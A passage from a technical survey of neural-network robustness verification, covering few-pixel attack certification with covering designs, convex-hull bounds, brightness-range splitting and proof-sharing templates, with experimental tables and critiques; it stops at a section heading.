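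A covering verification design is a covering whose blocks vary in size. Finding the fastest one requires comparing many candidates, and building each would take a lot of time and memory. CoVerD instead predicts how the block sizes are distributed, using formulas for their mean and variance. In the example, every point lies on 273 planes, so the average block size is 784 × 273 / 4,369, or about 49, whichever points the pixels occupy. Every pair of points lies on 17 planes, which fixes the standard deviation at about 6. Together with sampled success rates, these figures are enough to estimate the verification time. CoVerD then constructs only the chosen covering, generating blocks as it needs them instead of storing them all.

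The evaluation used five networks for MNIST digits, two for Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures in the same format) and one for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). On average, CoVerD was 1.3 times faster than Calzone at t = 3, 2.8 times at t = 4 and 5.1 times at t = 5. The speedup grows with t, as expected if the number of blocks limits Calzone's speed.

### Allowing only t changes inside a block

Both tools prove more than necessary, because the box for a 50-pixel block lets all 50 pixels change, though the attacker may change only t of them. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) removes most of this excess.

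The images that differ from the original in at most t pixels don't form a convex set, because the average of two such images can differ from the original in 2t pixels. Bound propagation reduces the problem to finding the smallest value of a linear function over the input region, and that value is the same for a set as for its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen showed that the hull consists of all images in the box for which the δᵢ add up to at most t, where δᵢ is the distance pixel i has moved from its original value, as a fraction of the distance to the end of its range in that direction.

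The smallest value of the linear function is its value at the original input minus the t largest reductions that individual pixels can cause. For example, let t be 2 and let the function be 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, where the three pixels range from −1 to 1 and have original values −0.3, 0 and 0.65. The function starts at 3.95, and the pixels can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. The box allows all three reductions, which gives −12, while allowing only the two largest gives the exact minimum, −10.6. In the small network that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen built around this function, the box gives a lower bound of −1, which is too low to prove that the output is never negative. The sharper rule gives a bound of 0.05, which proves it.

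Earlier work had used the same rule for single-channel images with pixels between 0 and 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended it to other pixel ranges and to colour images, where the contributions of a pixel's channels add up. They also tested a simpler shape that keeps the condition on the sum of the δᵢ but drops the box. In high dimensions, this shape has almost the same volume as the hull, but its bounds are much worse because one pixel can take up the whole allowed sum and move far outside its range. In the example, the bound falls to −19.15. For t above 4, even the plain box did better than this shape in their experiments.

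Coverings are still needed when the input is treated exactly. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied the new rule to whole images with t = 1, the weakest possible attack. On a fully connected MNIST network trained to resist attacks, it proved robustness for 94 of the 97 images that are robust. On the largest convolutional MNIST network it proved robustness for none of 94, and it proved none on the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The remaining slack comes from the ReLUs, and it is too large when any pixel in the image might change.

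Within blocks, the rule succeeded at least as often as the box in every setting tested. The gains were clearest for large blocks and small t, so CoVerD could start with larger blocks. On the hardest benchmarks for each network, with eight GPUs and a five-hour limit per image, the improved CoVerD was between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster than the original, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was slower only on some images that both versions finished within minutes.

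The sharper proofs are less reusable, though, because a proof that assumes at most three changed pixels doesn't cover four. A proof for a block's whole box holds for any number of changed pixels in the block, so a tool could keep it when a user raises t from 3 to 4.

### Fixing a few pixels and leaving the rest open

A block limits which pixels the attacker can change, but the verifier in *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) can also use regions without that limit. A set S of pixels and a level l define each of these regions, which contains the images with at most t changed pixels in total and at most t − l outside S. If S is a single pixel and l is 1, the region covers every attack that changes that pixel and any t − 1 others. On a 28×28 image, 784 such regions, one for each pixel, cover every attack at any t, including the 2.4 trillion choices of five pixels.

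These regions are enormous, but their bounds can still be useful. Suppose t is 3, the correct class leads by 20 on the original image, and the linear bound says that three particular pixels can cut the lead by 9, 8 and 7 and every other pixel by at most 2. Over the whole image, the bound allows a loss of 24, so the proof fails. For a region that requires one of the ordinary pixels to be among the three, the loss is at most 2 + 9 + 8 = 19 and the proof succeeds. Only the regions for the three sensitive pixels fail. (This keeps the same linear bound throughout. In reality the verifier recomputes it for each region, which usually tightens it further.)

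FocusBranch splits regions that fail verification. If a region's pixel set S has more than l pixels, FocusBranch covers S with smaller sets, using a covering design. Otherwise, it raises the level by one and creates a new region for each pixel that could be added to S. Before starting, it samples regions at every level, estimates how often they pass and how long each check takes, and picks the starting level with the lowest predicted total time. Starting at level t gives the same decomposition as the improved CoVerD.

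Deng and colleagues tested 11 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks at t = 5, leaving out images for which they already knew an attack. Within 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for the improved CoVerD and 100 for the original. CoVerD was tuned for a much longer limit of five hours. FocusBranch also runs its checks in batches on the GPU, which the improved CoVerD can't do. On convolutional networks FocusBranch mostly started at level t, so its lead there, 274 cases to 196, probably comes more from batching than from the new regions.

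The evidence for the regions themselves comes from tests in which Deng and colleagues switched off parts of FocusBranch on a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons. The tool verified 61 of 70 cases with both ways of splitting, 56 with covering designs alone, and 49 with one-pixel-at-a-time splitting alone.

### Continuous ranges

For brightness changes, a verifier has to cover a range of numbers instead of a collection of pixel sets. Brightening an image adds the same amount to every pixel, so the images for all amounts between two limits form a line segment, which a verifier can cut into sub-ranges as it does for rotations.

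The sub-ranges fit side by side without overlapping, so a failure wastes less work than in a covering design. If a sub-range fails and both halves succeed, the tool has made three calls, when starting with the halves would have taken two. If all calls take equal time, starting with the wider sub-ranges saves time when fewer than half of them fail. However, the best width is unknown at the start and varies along the range, since a classifier may easily tolerate a slightly brighter image but barely tolerate a much brighter one.

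VeeP, the tool presented in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022), handles this by working along the range and using the results of earlier steps to choose the width of the next. It fits curves to those results to estimate how quickly the underlying verifier gets through the range and how sensitive its success is to the width. As a simple illustration, suppose sub-ranges of width 0.01 and 0.02 left proved margins of 0.9 and 0.6. A straight line through these points reaches zero at a width of 0.04, so a sensible next width is a little less than 0.04.

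Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen evaluated VeeP on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, for changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP verified on average 96% of the largest neighbourhoods that can be certified in 29 minutes, while existing ways of splitting the range verified 73% in 58 minutes.

VeeP reuses less than a covering does, because a proof for one sub-range doesn't apply to the next. It uses earlier results only to predict how wide the next step can be. A bad prediction can waste a verifier call but can't make the final result unsound.

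## Building templates for many perturbations of one input

A covering saves proofs only where one large input region contains many small ones. Templates can also answer queries whose regions don't contain one another, such as those for different patch positions. To measure how often this works on their five-layer MNIST network, Fischer and colleagues drew 1,000 images for which a box verifier could prove the property on the ε region. They picked two random positions for a 2×2 patch on each image and checked at every layer whether the patch's state lay inside the ε region's state.

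| ε | Test images with a proof for the ε region | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.7% | 61.4% | 72.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| 0.2 | 81.4% | 62.9% | 77.1% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 86.6% |

For a box verifier, a proof for the ε region also proves the box computed at every layer, so these boxes are valid templates without changes. A single proof at ε = 0.1 would settle almost three quarters of the patch queries after two layers. The larger ε gives more matches, but its proof is available for fewer images.

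Fischer and colleagues conjecture two reasons why matches become more common with depth. The first is that each layer adds slack to an abstract state, which makes properties harder to prove but makes it more likely that one state contains another. The effect grows with ε. The patch's state loosens too, so slack can help only if the ε region's state loosens faster.

The second reason is that activations of similar-looking images, such as two handwritten 4s, move closer together from layer to layer, as the network turns pixel values into something more like the concept of a digit. Earlier research had found this for individual images, and it may also apply to whole regions of images. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of slack. If slack causes most of the matches, a more precise verifier will find fewer.

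### From one proof to a template

Suppose a user has r queries about one image and is willing to store m templates at layer k. The ideal templates T₁, …, Tₘ would maximise the number of queries whose state lies inside at least one Tⱼ, with the property proved for every Tⱼ. Finding them exactly is impractical because checking even one candidate is an NP-complete verification problem.

Fischer and colleagues simplify the problem by deriving each template from an input region with one adjustable size. For patches, they use the ε region around the image with the largest ε the verifier can prove, assuming that a larger region will contain more patch states. The full procedure with a zonotope verifier is as follows.

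1. A binary search finds the largest ε at which the verifier proves the property. Each trial is one pass through the whole network.
2. At each template layer, the tool takes the zonotope that the verifier computed for this ε region and replaces it with its bounding box.
3. Boxing adds points, so the proof for the zonotope may not hold for the box. A second binary search finds the largest factor β by which the tool can scale the box about its centre and still prove the property through the tail. The tool stores the scaled box.
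4. The tool matches each new query against the stored boxes. With several template layers, a miss at one layer leads to another test at the next, and only a query that misses every time runs through to the output.

If the first search finds no ε that works, the tool verifies all the queries in the ordinary way.

Neither search is guaranteed to find the true maximum, since zonotope verification can fail at one ε and succeed at a larger one. At worst, this leads to fewer matches, because the tool stores a box only after verifying it.

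The hidden-layer box of region A in the small worked network shows how the second search works. The box is [0, 2] × [0, 1], so its centre is (1, 0.5). Scaling by β gives the intervals 1 ± β for h₁ and 0.5 ± 0.5β for h₂, and the smallest margin over the scaled box is

(1 − β) − (0.5 + 0.5β) + 1.5 = 2 − 1.5β,

which is positive for β below 4/3. The tool doesn't know this formula and simply tries values. Between 1 and 2 it would try 1.5 (fails), 1.25 (passes), 1.375 (fails) and 1.3125 (passes), closing in on 4/3. At β = 1.3 the box is [−0.3, 2.3] × [−0.15, 1.15] and the margin is at least 0.05. Region C, which missed the original template because its h₂ reached 1.1, now matches.

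Part of the scaled box covers negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. If the tool cut the box off at zero, β could be almost 2. It would have to cut off the query's bounding box at zero too, since a zonotope can extend below zero even where the actual values don't.

Region D's zonotope passes, but its bounding box, [0, 3] × [−0.67, 2], fails, so the search has to try factors below 1. The largest factor that works is about 0.82. At β = 0.8 the box is [0.3, 2.7] × [−0.4, 1.73], with a margin of at least 0.06. This box contains the states of B and C but not the state of A, whose h₁ goes down to 0. Shrinking a box moves all its sides inwards, including sides that didn't cause the failure. A tool that also compared input regions would still verify A immediately, because region A is part of region D.

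The box in this method takes its proportions from the ε region, so neurons that vary a lot under small pixel changes get wide intervals. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) instead computes the image's activations at the template layer, which are a single point, and expands a box around that point for as long as the property can still be proved. The goal is to reuse the templates on rounded or pruned copies of a network, but the expansion step involves only the original network.

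If each search takes ten steps, building one template for layers 2 and 3 of a seven-layer network takes 70 layer passes for ε and another 50 + 40 for the two values of β, about as much work as 23 ordinary queries. This is a small addition when verifying 729 patch positions, but with only 30 queries the template would save almost nothing.

### Patch experiments

Fischer and colleagues tested the method on four fully connected networks: one with seven layers of 200 neurons and one with nine layers of 500 for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained all four with interval bounds to resist patches, a kind of training that suits box templates. Das and colleagues later found generally lower match rates on networks trained without certified bounds. The MNIST networks classify 98.3% and 95.3% of test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 networks 48.8% and 48.1%. The queries covered every position of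 a 2×2 patch on the first 100 test images of each data set, 729 per MNIST image and 961 per CIFAR-10 image. The baseline was the zonotope verifier DeepZ, run on a desktop processor without templates.

The first choice is which layer to use for the template. The next table gives results for the seven-layer networks with one template per image, built from the ε region over the whole image. Times are per image and include building the template.

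| Template layer | MNIST queries matched | MNIST time | CIFAR-10 queries matched | CIFAR-10 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.10 s | – | 3.27 s |
| 1 | 18.6% | 1.94 s | 0.1% | 2.98 s |
| 2 | 85.6% | 1.15 s | 27.1% | 2.53 s |
| 3 | 94.1% | 1.22 s | 33.7% | 2.32 s |
| 4 | 95.2% | 1.41 s | 34.4% | 2.47 s |
| 2 and 3 | 94.1% | 1.09 s | 33.7% | 2.49 s |

On MNIST, most matches are already possible at layer 2. Matching at layer 3 instead raises the match rate by 8.5 percentage points, but every query then goes through one more layer, so the total time rises slightly. Beyond layer 3 the match rate barely changes, ending at 95.7%, and each extra layer reduces the work a match saves. With templates at both layers 2 and 3, queries that match at layer 2 stop there, and the rest can still match at layer 3. Adding a third template layer slowed the run to 1.14 s.

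Differences of a few tenths of a second in the CIFAR-10 column are weak evidence. The run with a template at layer 1 took 9% less time than the baseline, even though about one query per image matched, so reuse can't have saved anything. Fischer and colleagues chose layers 2 and 3 for both data sets in the remaining patch experiments, although layer 3 alone was nominally the fastest on CIFAR-10.

They also worked out how fast the method could have been on the seven-layer MNIST network if every query had matched.

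| Template layer | Speedup achieved | Speedup if every query matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 2.51 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.56 |

At layers 3 and 4, the simple way of choosing templates is close to the best possible, so a cleverer method would gain little. The room for improvement is at layers 1 and 2, where a template that contained more states would help a lot. The overheads matter less. Based on these timings, building the template took about 0.06 s per image, or as long as about 20 patch queries, and testing all 729 queries against it took about 0.05 s. If both had taken no time, the ceiling at layer 2 would have risen from 2.51 to 2.90.

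### Why one template beat four

A tool can match more queries by building several templates, each for a different mask, which is a set of pixels. The source region for a mask lets the pixels in the mask change by up to ε and holds all the others fixed. The tool searches for the largest provable ε for each mask separately. When fewer pixels can change, the provable ε is usually larger, so the template is more likely to match patches that fall inside the mask.

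Fischer and colleagues compared three sets of masks on the seven-layer MNIST network, with templates at layers 2 and 3. With one mask over the whole image, 94.1% of queries matched a template and verification took 1.11 s per image. With two masks, one for the central 6×6 pixels and one for everything else, 94.6% matched and it took 1.41 s. With four masks, one for each quarter of the image, 95.0% matched but it took 3.49 s, longer than the 2.14 s baseline without templates.

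Four templates therefore matched about seven more queries per image than one template but took 2.4 s longer, even though a whole query takes only about 3 ms without sharing. More templates could add few matches because DeepZ could prove only 97.0% of the queries and one template already matched 94.1%. Fischer and colleagues attribute the slowdown to generating and matching the additional templates, but judging by the single-template timings, three more templates should have added well under a second. The masked templates must have taken much longer than the plain one, and the published totals don't show whether generating or matching them was responsible.

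So they used one template per image for the main comparison.

| Network | Queries DeepZ can prove | Queries matched | Time without templates | Time with templates | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 × 200 | 97.0% | 94.1% | 2.10 s | 1.10 s | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 9 × 500 | 95.3% | 93.0% | 2.70 s | 1.32 s | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 200 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 3.28 s | 2.45 s | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 × 500 | 46.2% | 34.2% | 5.48 s | 4.48 s | 1.2 |

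For 3×3 patches the speedups were about 1.6 on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10.

Match rates on CIFAR-10 are low mostly because of the networks, not the templates. A query with a real counterexample can never match, because its state contains a point that leads to a wrong answer and no valid template contains such a point. Queries that are true but too hard for DeepZ could match in principle, but Fischer and colleagues designed the method to save time, not to prove more queries. Of the queries that DeepZ could prove on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, about 80% matched. The 58% of queries that DeepZ could not prove went through the full network anyway, and the containment tests only made them slower.

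Those failures matter less if the user only wants certified accuracy. An image counts as robust to patches only if every position is proved, so a tool computing certified accuracy can stop at the first failure. The tests instead ran all the queries on each image and combined the answers at the end. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, only 29% of images passed at every position. Stopping early on the others would have saved time with or without templates. It would probably also have raised the relative gain from templates, because a larger share of the remaining queries could match one.

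### Rotation, contrast and brightness

Every patch region contains the original image, so a template centred on that image is a natural choice. Not every slice of a rotation range contains it. The slice from 30 to 31 degrees, for example, contains only tilted images, and their activations may be far from those of the upright one. Fischer and colleagues therefore cut the full range into m equal chunks, rotate the image to the middle angle of each chunk, and build a template from the ε region around each rotated image. These chunks are much wider than the slices used as queries.

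They tried this on the seven-layer MNIST network with 100 images. The first test used one template and combined rotation by up to 2 degrees with contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%. They ran it at four levels of subdivision. Das and colleagues, who reused the setting, report that these levels gave 64, 216, 512 and 1,000 queries per image.

| Queries per image | Images verified | Queries DeepZ can prove | Queries matched | Time without templates | Time with templates | Speedup |
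|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 73% | 87.3% | 73.1% | 3.06 s | 1.87 s | 1.6 |
| 216 | 91% | 94.8% | 91.0% | 9.29 s | 3.81 s | 2.4 |
| 512 | 93% | 95.9% | 94.2% | 20.64 s | 7.48 s | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 96.5% | 94.9% | 38.50 s | 13.38 s | 2.9 |

Finer slices make a template more useful because they produce smaller states, which fit inside the template more often, and because they spread the time for building the template over more queries. This makes a finer subdivision practical. Verifying 512 slices with a template took less time than verifying 216 without one, and it certified 93 images instead of 91.

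The second test used a much wider range, rotation by up to 40 degrees in either direction, cut into 200 slices. DeepZ proved 82.1% of them.

| Templates | Queries matched | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.79 s |
| 1 | 38.0% | 9.15 s |
| 2 | 41.1% | 9.21 s |
| 3 | 58.5% | 8.34 s |

Several templates were worthwhile here, unlike in the patch experiment. A single template at 0 degrees is up to 40 degrees away from the slices it should match, and most of those slices fail to match it, so better-placed templates can help more. Each match also saves more time, because an ordinary query took about 59 milliseconds instead of 3.

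The second template added almost nothing. With two chunks, the templates sit at 20 degrees to the left and right, so neither is centred on the upright image. With three, they sit at 0 degrees and about 27 degrees to each side. One possible explanation is that the network tolerates the largest changes near upright digits, so a template there covers the most slices. Even with three templates, more than a quarter of the provable slices remained unmatched, and Fischer and colleagues didn't report results for four or more.

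This test is better evidence about templates than about whether the certificates are useful. Only 15% of images passed on the whole range, so for the other 85% the 200 proofs did not provide a guarantee over that range.

### Why convolutional layers delay matching

All four networks in these experiments are fully connected, so every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Most image classifiers used in practice have many convolutional layers, where each neuron receives input only from a small window, often 3×3.

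Fischer and colleagues point out that a match with a box template fails if even one neuron varies under the query but not under the template's source region. For example, a template might come from a mask over the top left quarter of the image, while the query is a patch in the bottom right. In a fully connected network, the first layer mixes all the pixels, so the mask gives nearly every neuron some room to vary. In a convolutional network, the mask doesn't affect the neurons in the bottom right after one layer, so their intervals in the template are single points, and the patch moves their values off those points. No match is possible until later layers have spread the mask's effect across the whole image. Recurrent networks, which read their input piece by piece, have the same problem.

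A template built from an ε region over the whole image lets every neuron's value vary, but often by less than a patch can change it. Suppose the pixels around the patch are black (value 0), and consider a first-layer neuron whose weights all have size w. A 2×2 patch can raise four pixels by 1 each, which changes the neuron's input by up to 4w. At ε = 0.1, the ε region changes the input by up to 0.1w for each pixel the neuron depends on. That adds up to 78.4w for a fully connected neuron, which depends on all 784 pixels, but only 0.9w for a neuron with a 3×3 window. By this rough count, a neuron has to depend on at least 40 pixels before the ε region affects it as much as the patch does. With 3×3 windows, that first happens in the third layer, where each neuron depends on a 7×7 area.

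Only the few neurons near the patch cause the miss, since all the others keep their original values, which the template contains. But one neuron outside its interval is enough. (This is also why real fully connected networks match less often than the count suggests: on the seven-layer MNIST network, all 200 neurons fitted at layer 1 for only 18.6% of queries.)

Matching in a convolutional network can therefore only happen in layers that combine information from large parts of the image. These layers come late, after most of the computation is done, so a match saves little. Das and colleagues tried templates in the linear layers that follow the convolutions and found only minor gains.

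Fischer and colleagues suggest that other ways of building templates could help. Ugare and colleagues expand a box directly at the hidden layer, which removes one obstacle because the template's width no longer depends on which pixels can reach a neuron. Their tests included convolutional networks, and they report a median speedup of 1.55 over DeepZ for networks with rounded weights. But they carried templates from one version of a network to another, so the speedup doesn't measure how many different perturbations such a box would contain when the network stays the same.

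## Building templates for inputs not seen in advance

A template built for one image is worth building only when that image comes with hundreds of queries. Certified accuracy on a test set usually involves one query per image, so a useful template would have to match the ε regions around images not seen when it was built. In *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021), an early version of the paper on shared certificates, Sprecher, Fischer and colleagues first checked whether one image's proof can also verify another image's query. On their five-layer MNIST network, they grouped each image with up to five others that had the closest activations at layer 4, then compared the box states of the ε = 0.1 regions within each group.

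In 88% of the pairs, the two states overlapped on at least 90% of the neurons in layer 5. But one state contained the other on that many neurons in only 6% of pairs, and a match requires containment on every neuron in the layer. For random pairs showing the same digit, the figures were 14% and 1%.

A single box around the whole group works much better. Sprecher and colleagues took the smallest box containing every state in a group, which averaged just under six states, and tried to prove it with an exact MILP solver. They succeeded for 97% of groups, and for 94% on a convolutional network. A box around the states of several similar digits is therefore usually a valid template, and it also covers the space between those states, where a new digit's state may fall.

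### From training images to templates

The procedure runs once for each digit and template layer, because a template proves only that one particular class wins.

1. The tool pushes the ε region of every training image to the template layer and keeps the states of images whose property it can prove.
2. It clusters these states by how hard they are to verify together. For a pair of states, the solver finds the largest lead e that a wrong class can take over the right one anywhere in their joint box. The distance between the two states is exp(e), which is below 1 if the joint box is safe. Solving a MILP for every pair would take too long, so the tool does this only for near neighbours and gives all other pairs a maximal distance.
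3. It joins each cluster, about 50 images at the start, into one box and tries to prove the box exactly.
4. If the proof fails, the solver returns a counterexample, a point in the box where a wrong class wins. The tool cuts that point off with a half-space and tries again, up to 30 times.
5. It merges templates in pairs, starting with those whose centres are closest. A merged template replaces the two old ones if the solver can prove it. When no more pairs merge, the tool keeps the m templates that cover the most training states.
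6. It widens each remaining template by a fixed factor at a time until the proof fails, and stores the last version that passed.

The small worked network, with margin y = h₁ − h₂ + 1.5, shows why the cuts help. The regions with ε = 0.25 around the inputs (0.5, 0) and (1.75, 0.25) have hidden-layer boxes [0, 1] × [0, 1] and [1.5, 2.5] × [1, 2], and both are safe. The joint box, [0, 2.5] × [0, 2], fails because the margin is −0.5 at the corner (0, 2).

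The tool draws a line from the centre of the box, (1.25, 1), to the counterexample and places a cut at right angles to it. This gives a constraint of the form

−1.25h₁ + h₂ ≤ c.

The left-hand side is 2 at the counterexample and at most 1 on the two original boxes, so any c from 1 up to 2 removes the counterexample without losing a training state. With c = 1.05, every remaining point has a margin of at least 0.26 and the template is valid. With c = 1.95, the cut removes very little, the margin can still fall to −0.46, and the tool has to add another cut. Sprecher and colleagues place their cuts close to the training states. This removes more of the box but takes fewer constraints, which speeds up the preparation and the later containment tests.

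The finished template matches inputs that neither original box would. For example, the ε = 0.25 region around (1, 0.25) has the state [0.75, 1.75] × [0.25, 1.25]. Neither original box contains this state, but the joint box does, and the state satisfies the cut.

### The MNIST test

Sprecher and colleagues prepared templates for the five-layer network at layers 3 and 4, with up to 25 for each digit and layer. They then verified the whole MNIST test set with zonotopes, continuing through the remaining layers whenever no template covered a query. Verification without templates took about 292 seconds, or 29 milliseconds per image.

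The next table gives their results for widened templates at ε = 0.05. The predicted saving assumes that all five layers take equal time and that matching takes no time, so a match at layer 3 saves two fifths of a query's time and a match at layer 4 saves one fifth.

| Template shape | Layer | Queries matched | Total time | Predicted saving | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 3 | 30.5% | 257.8 s | 12.2% | 11.8% |
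| Box | 4 | 59.0% | 258.0 s | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Box | 3 and 4 | 60.6% | 241.4 s | 18.2% | 17.4% |
| Box with cuts | 3 | 41.8% | 254.6 s | 16.7% | 12.8% |
| Box with cuts | 4 | 63.6% | 270.4 s | 12.7% | 7.4% |

Boxes at both layers matched 60.6% of the queries but saved only 17% of the time, and the prediction accounts for nearly all of this. Of the 60.6%, 30.5 points matched at layer 3 and skipped two layers. The other 30.1 points matched at layer 4 and skipped only one. So the saving should be

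0.305 × 2/5 + 0.301 × 1/5 ≈ 18%.

The containment test took almost no time, but the matches came too late in the network. Even if every query had matched at layer 3, the saving would have been only 40%.

At ε = 0.1 the boxes matched less often, 49.2% over both layers, and the total time fell by about 12%, to 257.8 seconds.

Going from one template per digit and layer to a limit of 25 raised the match rate from 21.3% to 60.6%. A higher limit would probably not have helped much, because at ε = 0.05 the procedure found only 6 to 24 templates. Widening raised the match rate by only 1.4 percentage points and cut the total time by less than two seconds.

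### Why cut boxes matched more but ran no faster

With cuts, the share of matched queries reached 65.2% at ε = 0.05 and 54.5% at ε = 0.1, but the best total time was slightly worse than with plain boxes. The table shows that the cuts matched another 4.6% of the queries at layer 4, each of which skipped one layer. That should have saved about 3 seconds over the whole test set, but the run took 12 seconds longer.

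The predicted and measured savings differ because containment tests take time. Every cut adds arithmetic, and a digit can have more than 20 templates. Judging by the difference, the tests at layer 4 took about 1.5 milliseconds per image, a quarter of the time for a whole layer.

At layer 3 the cuts raised the match rate by 11 points and did save time overall, but only 3 seconds compared with plain boxes. They would save more if the rest of the network took longer to verify, since each extra match would then skip more work.

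The same problem was worse on the convolutional network. Sprecher and colleagues placed templates after its first fully connected layer, where widened boxes matched about 35% of the queries and boxes with cuts matched about 65%. Their times for the ten digits add up to a 0.3% saving with widened boxes and a 3% slowdown with cut boxes. Most of the work was in the convolutions before the template layer.

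### How far the objections hold

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) criticise prepared templates on three grounds in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They work on a competing method that verifies several inputs in one joint query, but their objections are specific enough to check.

Preparing the templates reportedly takes several hours. The measured saving on MNIST is 51 seconds per 10,000 queries, or about 5 milliseconds per query. If preparation takes two hours, the user needs about 1.4 million queries, equal to 141 passes through the test set, to make up for the preparation time. Templates are therefore not worth preparing for someone who wants to compute certified accuracy only once. The preparation time matters less for a network that will be queried steadily for years, because preparation happens only once for a given network and kind of region.

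Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also object that the preparation doesn't use the actual queries and relies on them resembling the training data. On MNIST this assumption is partly right, since most test regions did match, but the match rate varied a lot by digit. On the convolutional network, widened boxes matched 73% of the 1s but only 6% of the 5s. Low robustness doesn't explain the low rate for 5s, because the verifier could prove 88% of them without templates. Cuts raised their match rate to 60%, which suggests that the boxes mostly failed because of unsafe corners, not because the test 5s looked different from the training ones.

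More varied data would probably be harder to handle, because a template for 50 different images has to account for the unstable neurons of all 50. Das and colleagues studied queries around a common image, so their measurements don't show how quickly this set of neurons grows across images. It probably grows faster for photographs than for handwritten digits.

The third objection is that shared certificates work only with incomplete verification, which can understate a network's robustness. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen give an example with 100 test digits, a small convolutional network and ε = 0.1. The network classified 88 of the images correctly. A complete verifier proved 69 of those robust (78%), but the zonotope verifier DeepZ proved only 56 (63%). Someone comparing two networks with DeepZ could therefore pick the less robust one.

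This is true of the published tool, but templates don't require it. The soundness theorem allows any sound verifier, including a complete one, to handle queries that match no template, and the stored templates already have exact proofs. However, templates may not save a complete verifier much time. The exactly certified templates proved no queries that zonotopes couldn't, so they seem to match mostly easy ones. A complete verifier that begins with a quick bound would settle those quickly anyway and spend most of its time on the hard ones.

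Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also compare speedups, at most 1.21 for shared certificates against 1.4 to 2.6 for their own method on similar sets of 100 images. The 1.21 matches the MNIST result above (292 seconds divided by 241), but the two baselines are very different. DeepZ took 29 milliseconds per image, and the complete verifier on which their tool builds took about seven minutes per image on a network of the same size. (The two networks had different training, so this is only a rough comparison.)

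### Patterns of neurons that are on or off

The clustering procedure starts from the states of particular regions and enlarges them. Another way to build a template is to look for a simple rule about a hidden layer that guarantees the output. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) uses rules that fix some neurons of a layer as on, fix others as off, and leave the rest free. If every input that produces this on/off pattern provably has the right output, the pattern is a template.

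In the small worked network, "h₂ is off" is such a pattern, because the margin is then h₁ + 1.5, which is always positive. Unlike a box, the pattern puts no limit on h₁, so it covers infinitely many regions that are too large for any box template. Matching is also quick, because the verifier only has to check that each neuron named in the pattern is stable and has the right setting for the query's region.

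Gopinath and colleagues find patterns by running many inputs through the network, recording which neurons of a layer are on or off, and training a decision tree to predict the output from these settings. Each path through the tree that leads only to correct predictions gives a candidate pattern. They try to prove the candidates with a complete verifier, starting with those that the most inputs follow. If a proof fails, they also fix every neuron that has the same setting for all inputs that follow the pattern. If that fails too, they fix the whole layer to the settings of a single input.

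They tried this on one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has six layers of 50 neurons. One pattern at layer 5, for the advisory "clear of conflict", covered 109,417 of about 384,000 sample inputs. To prove the advisory for a given range of flight situations, they proved separately that the pattern implies the advisory and that every input in the range follows the pattern. The first proof took 5 minutes and the second took 2, whereas the verifier took 31 minutes to prove the property directly.

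Only the 2-minute part depends on the range of situations. Gopinath and colleagues note that a pattern, once found, can serve for other properties with the same required output, so a second range that matched the pattern would have needed only its own short proof. Their experiments don't include such a case. The same layer-5 pattern was the best candidate for two further properties, but it covered only 5,276 of 7,618 sample inputs for one and 256 of 441 for the other. They proved both properties by splitting the ranges into many cases and checking these in parallel, without reusing the proof about the pattern.

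The pattern was also much narrower than it first looked. The proof succeeded only with 48 of the 50 neurons in layer 5 fixed. A query can match such a template only if nearly all the neurons in the layer are stable over the query's region and those neurons are in the states the template requires.

Later work tries to loosen the patterns or find smaller ones. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool whose rules can also contain thresholds, such as "this neuron is at most 5.02", which makes them boxes with some sides open. To prove a rule, though, the tool encloses the sample inputs that satisfy it in one box at the input and another at the hidden layer. The proof covers only points inside both boxes, so a new query would have to fit into both. On an MNIST network, the tool proved one rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but that rule was about the last layer, where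 there is no tail to skip. For a rule about the layer before, which has 32 neurons, it ran for 20 minutes and ruled out only six of the nine wrong digits.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) describes the ideal case, in which all inputs of a class follow one pattern that the verifier has proved. Its follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), searches for the smallest patterns that still work, because fixing fewer neurons covers more unseen inputs. For larger networks, it only estimates these patterns, because current verifiers can't handle the proofs. Unproved patterns may help explain a network but can't serve as templates.

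The closest thing to a test over many inputs involved running the network, not verifying it. Gopinath and colleagues let an MNIST classifier stop early when an image matched a known pattern, which cut running time by 22%. Accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03% because they had checked the patterns on sample images instead of proving them. They didn't time the patterns over a large family of verification queries.

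### Working backwards from the output

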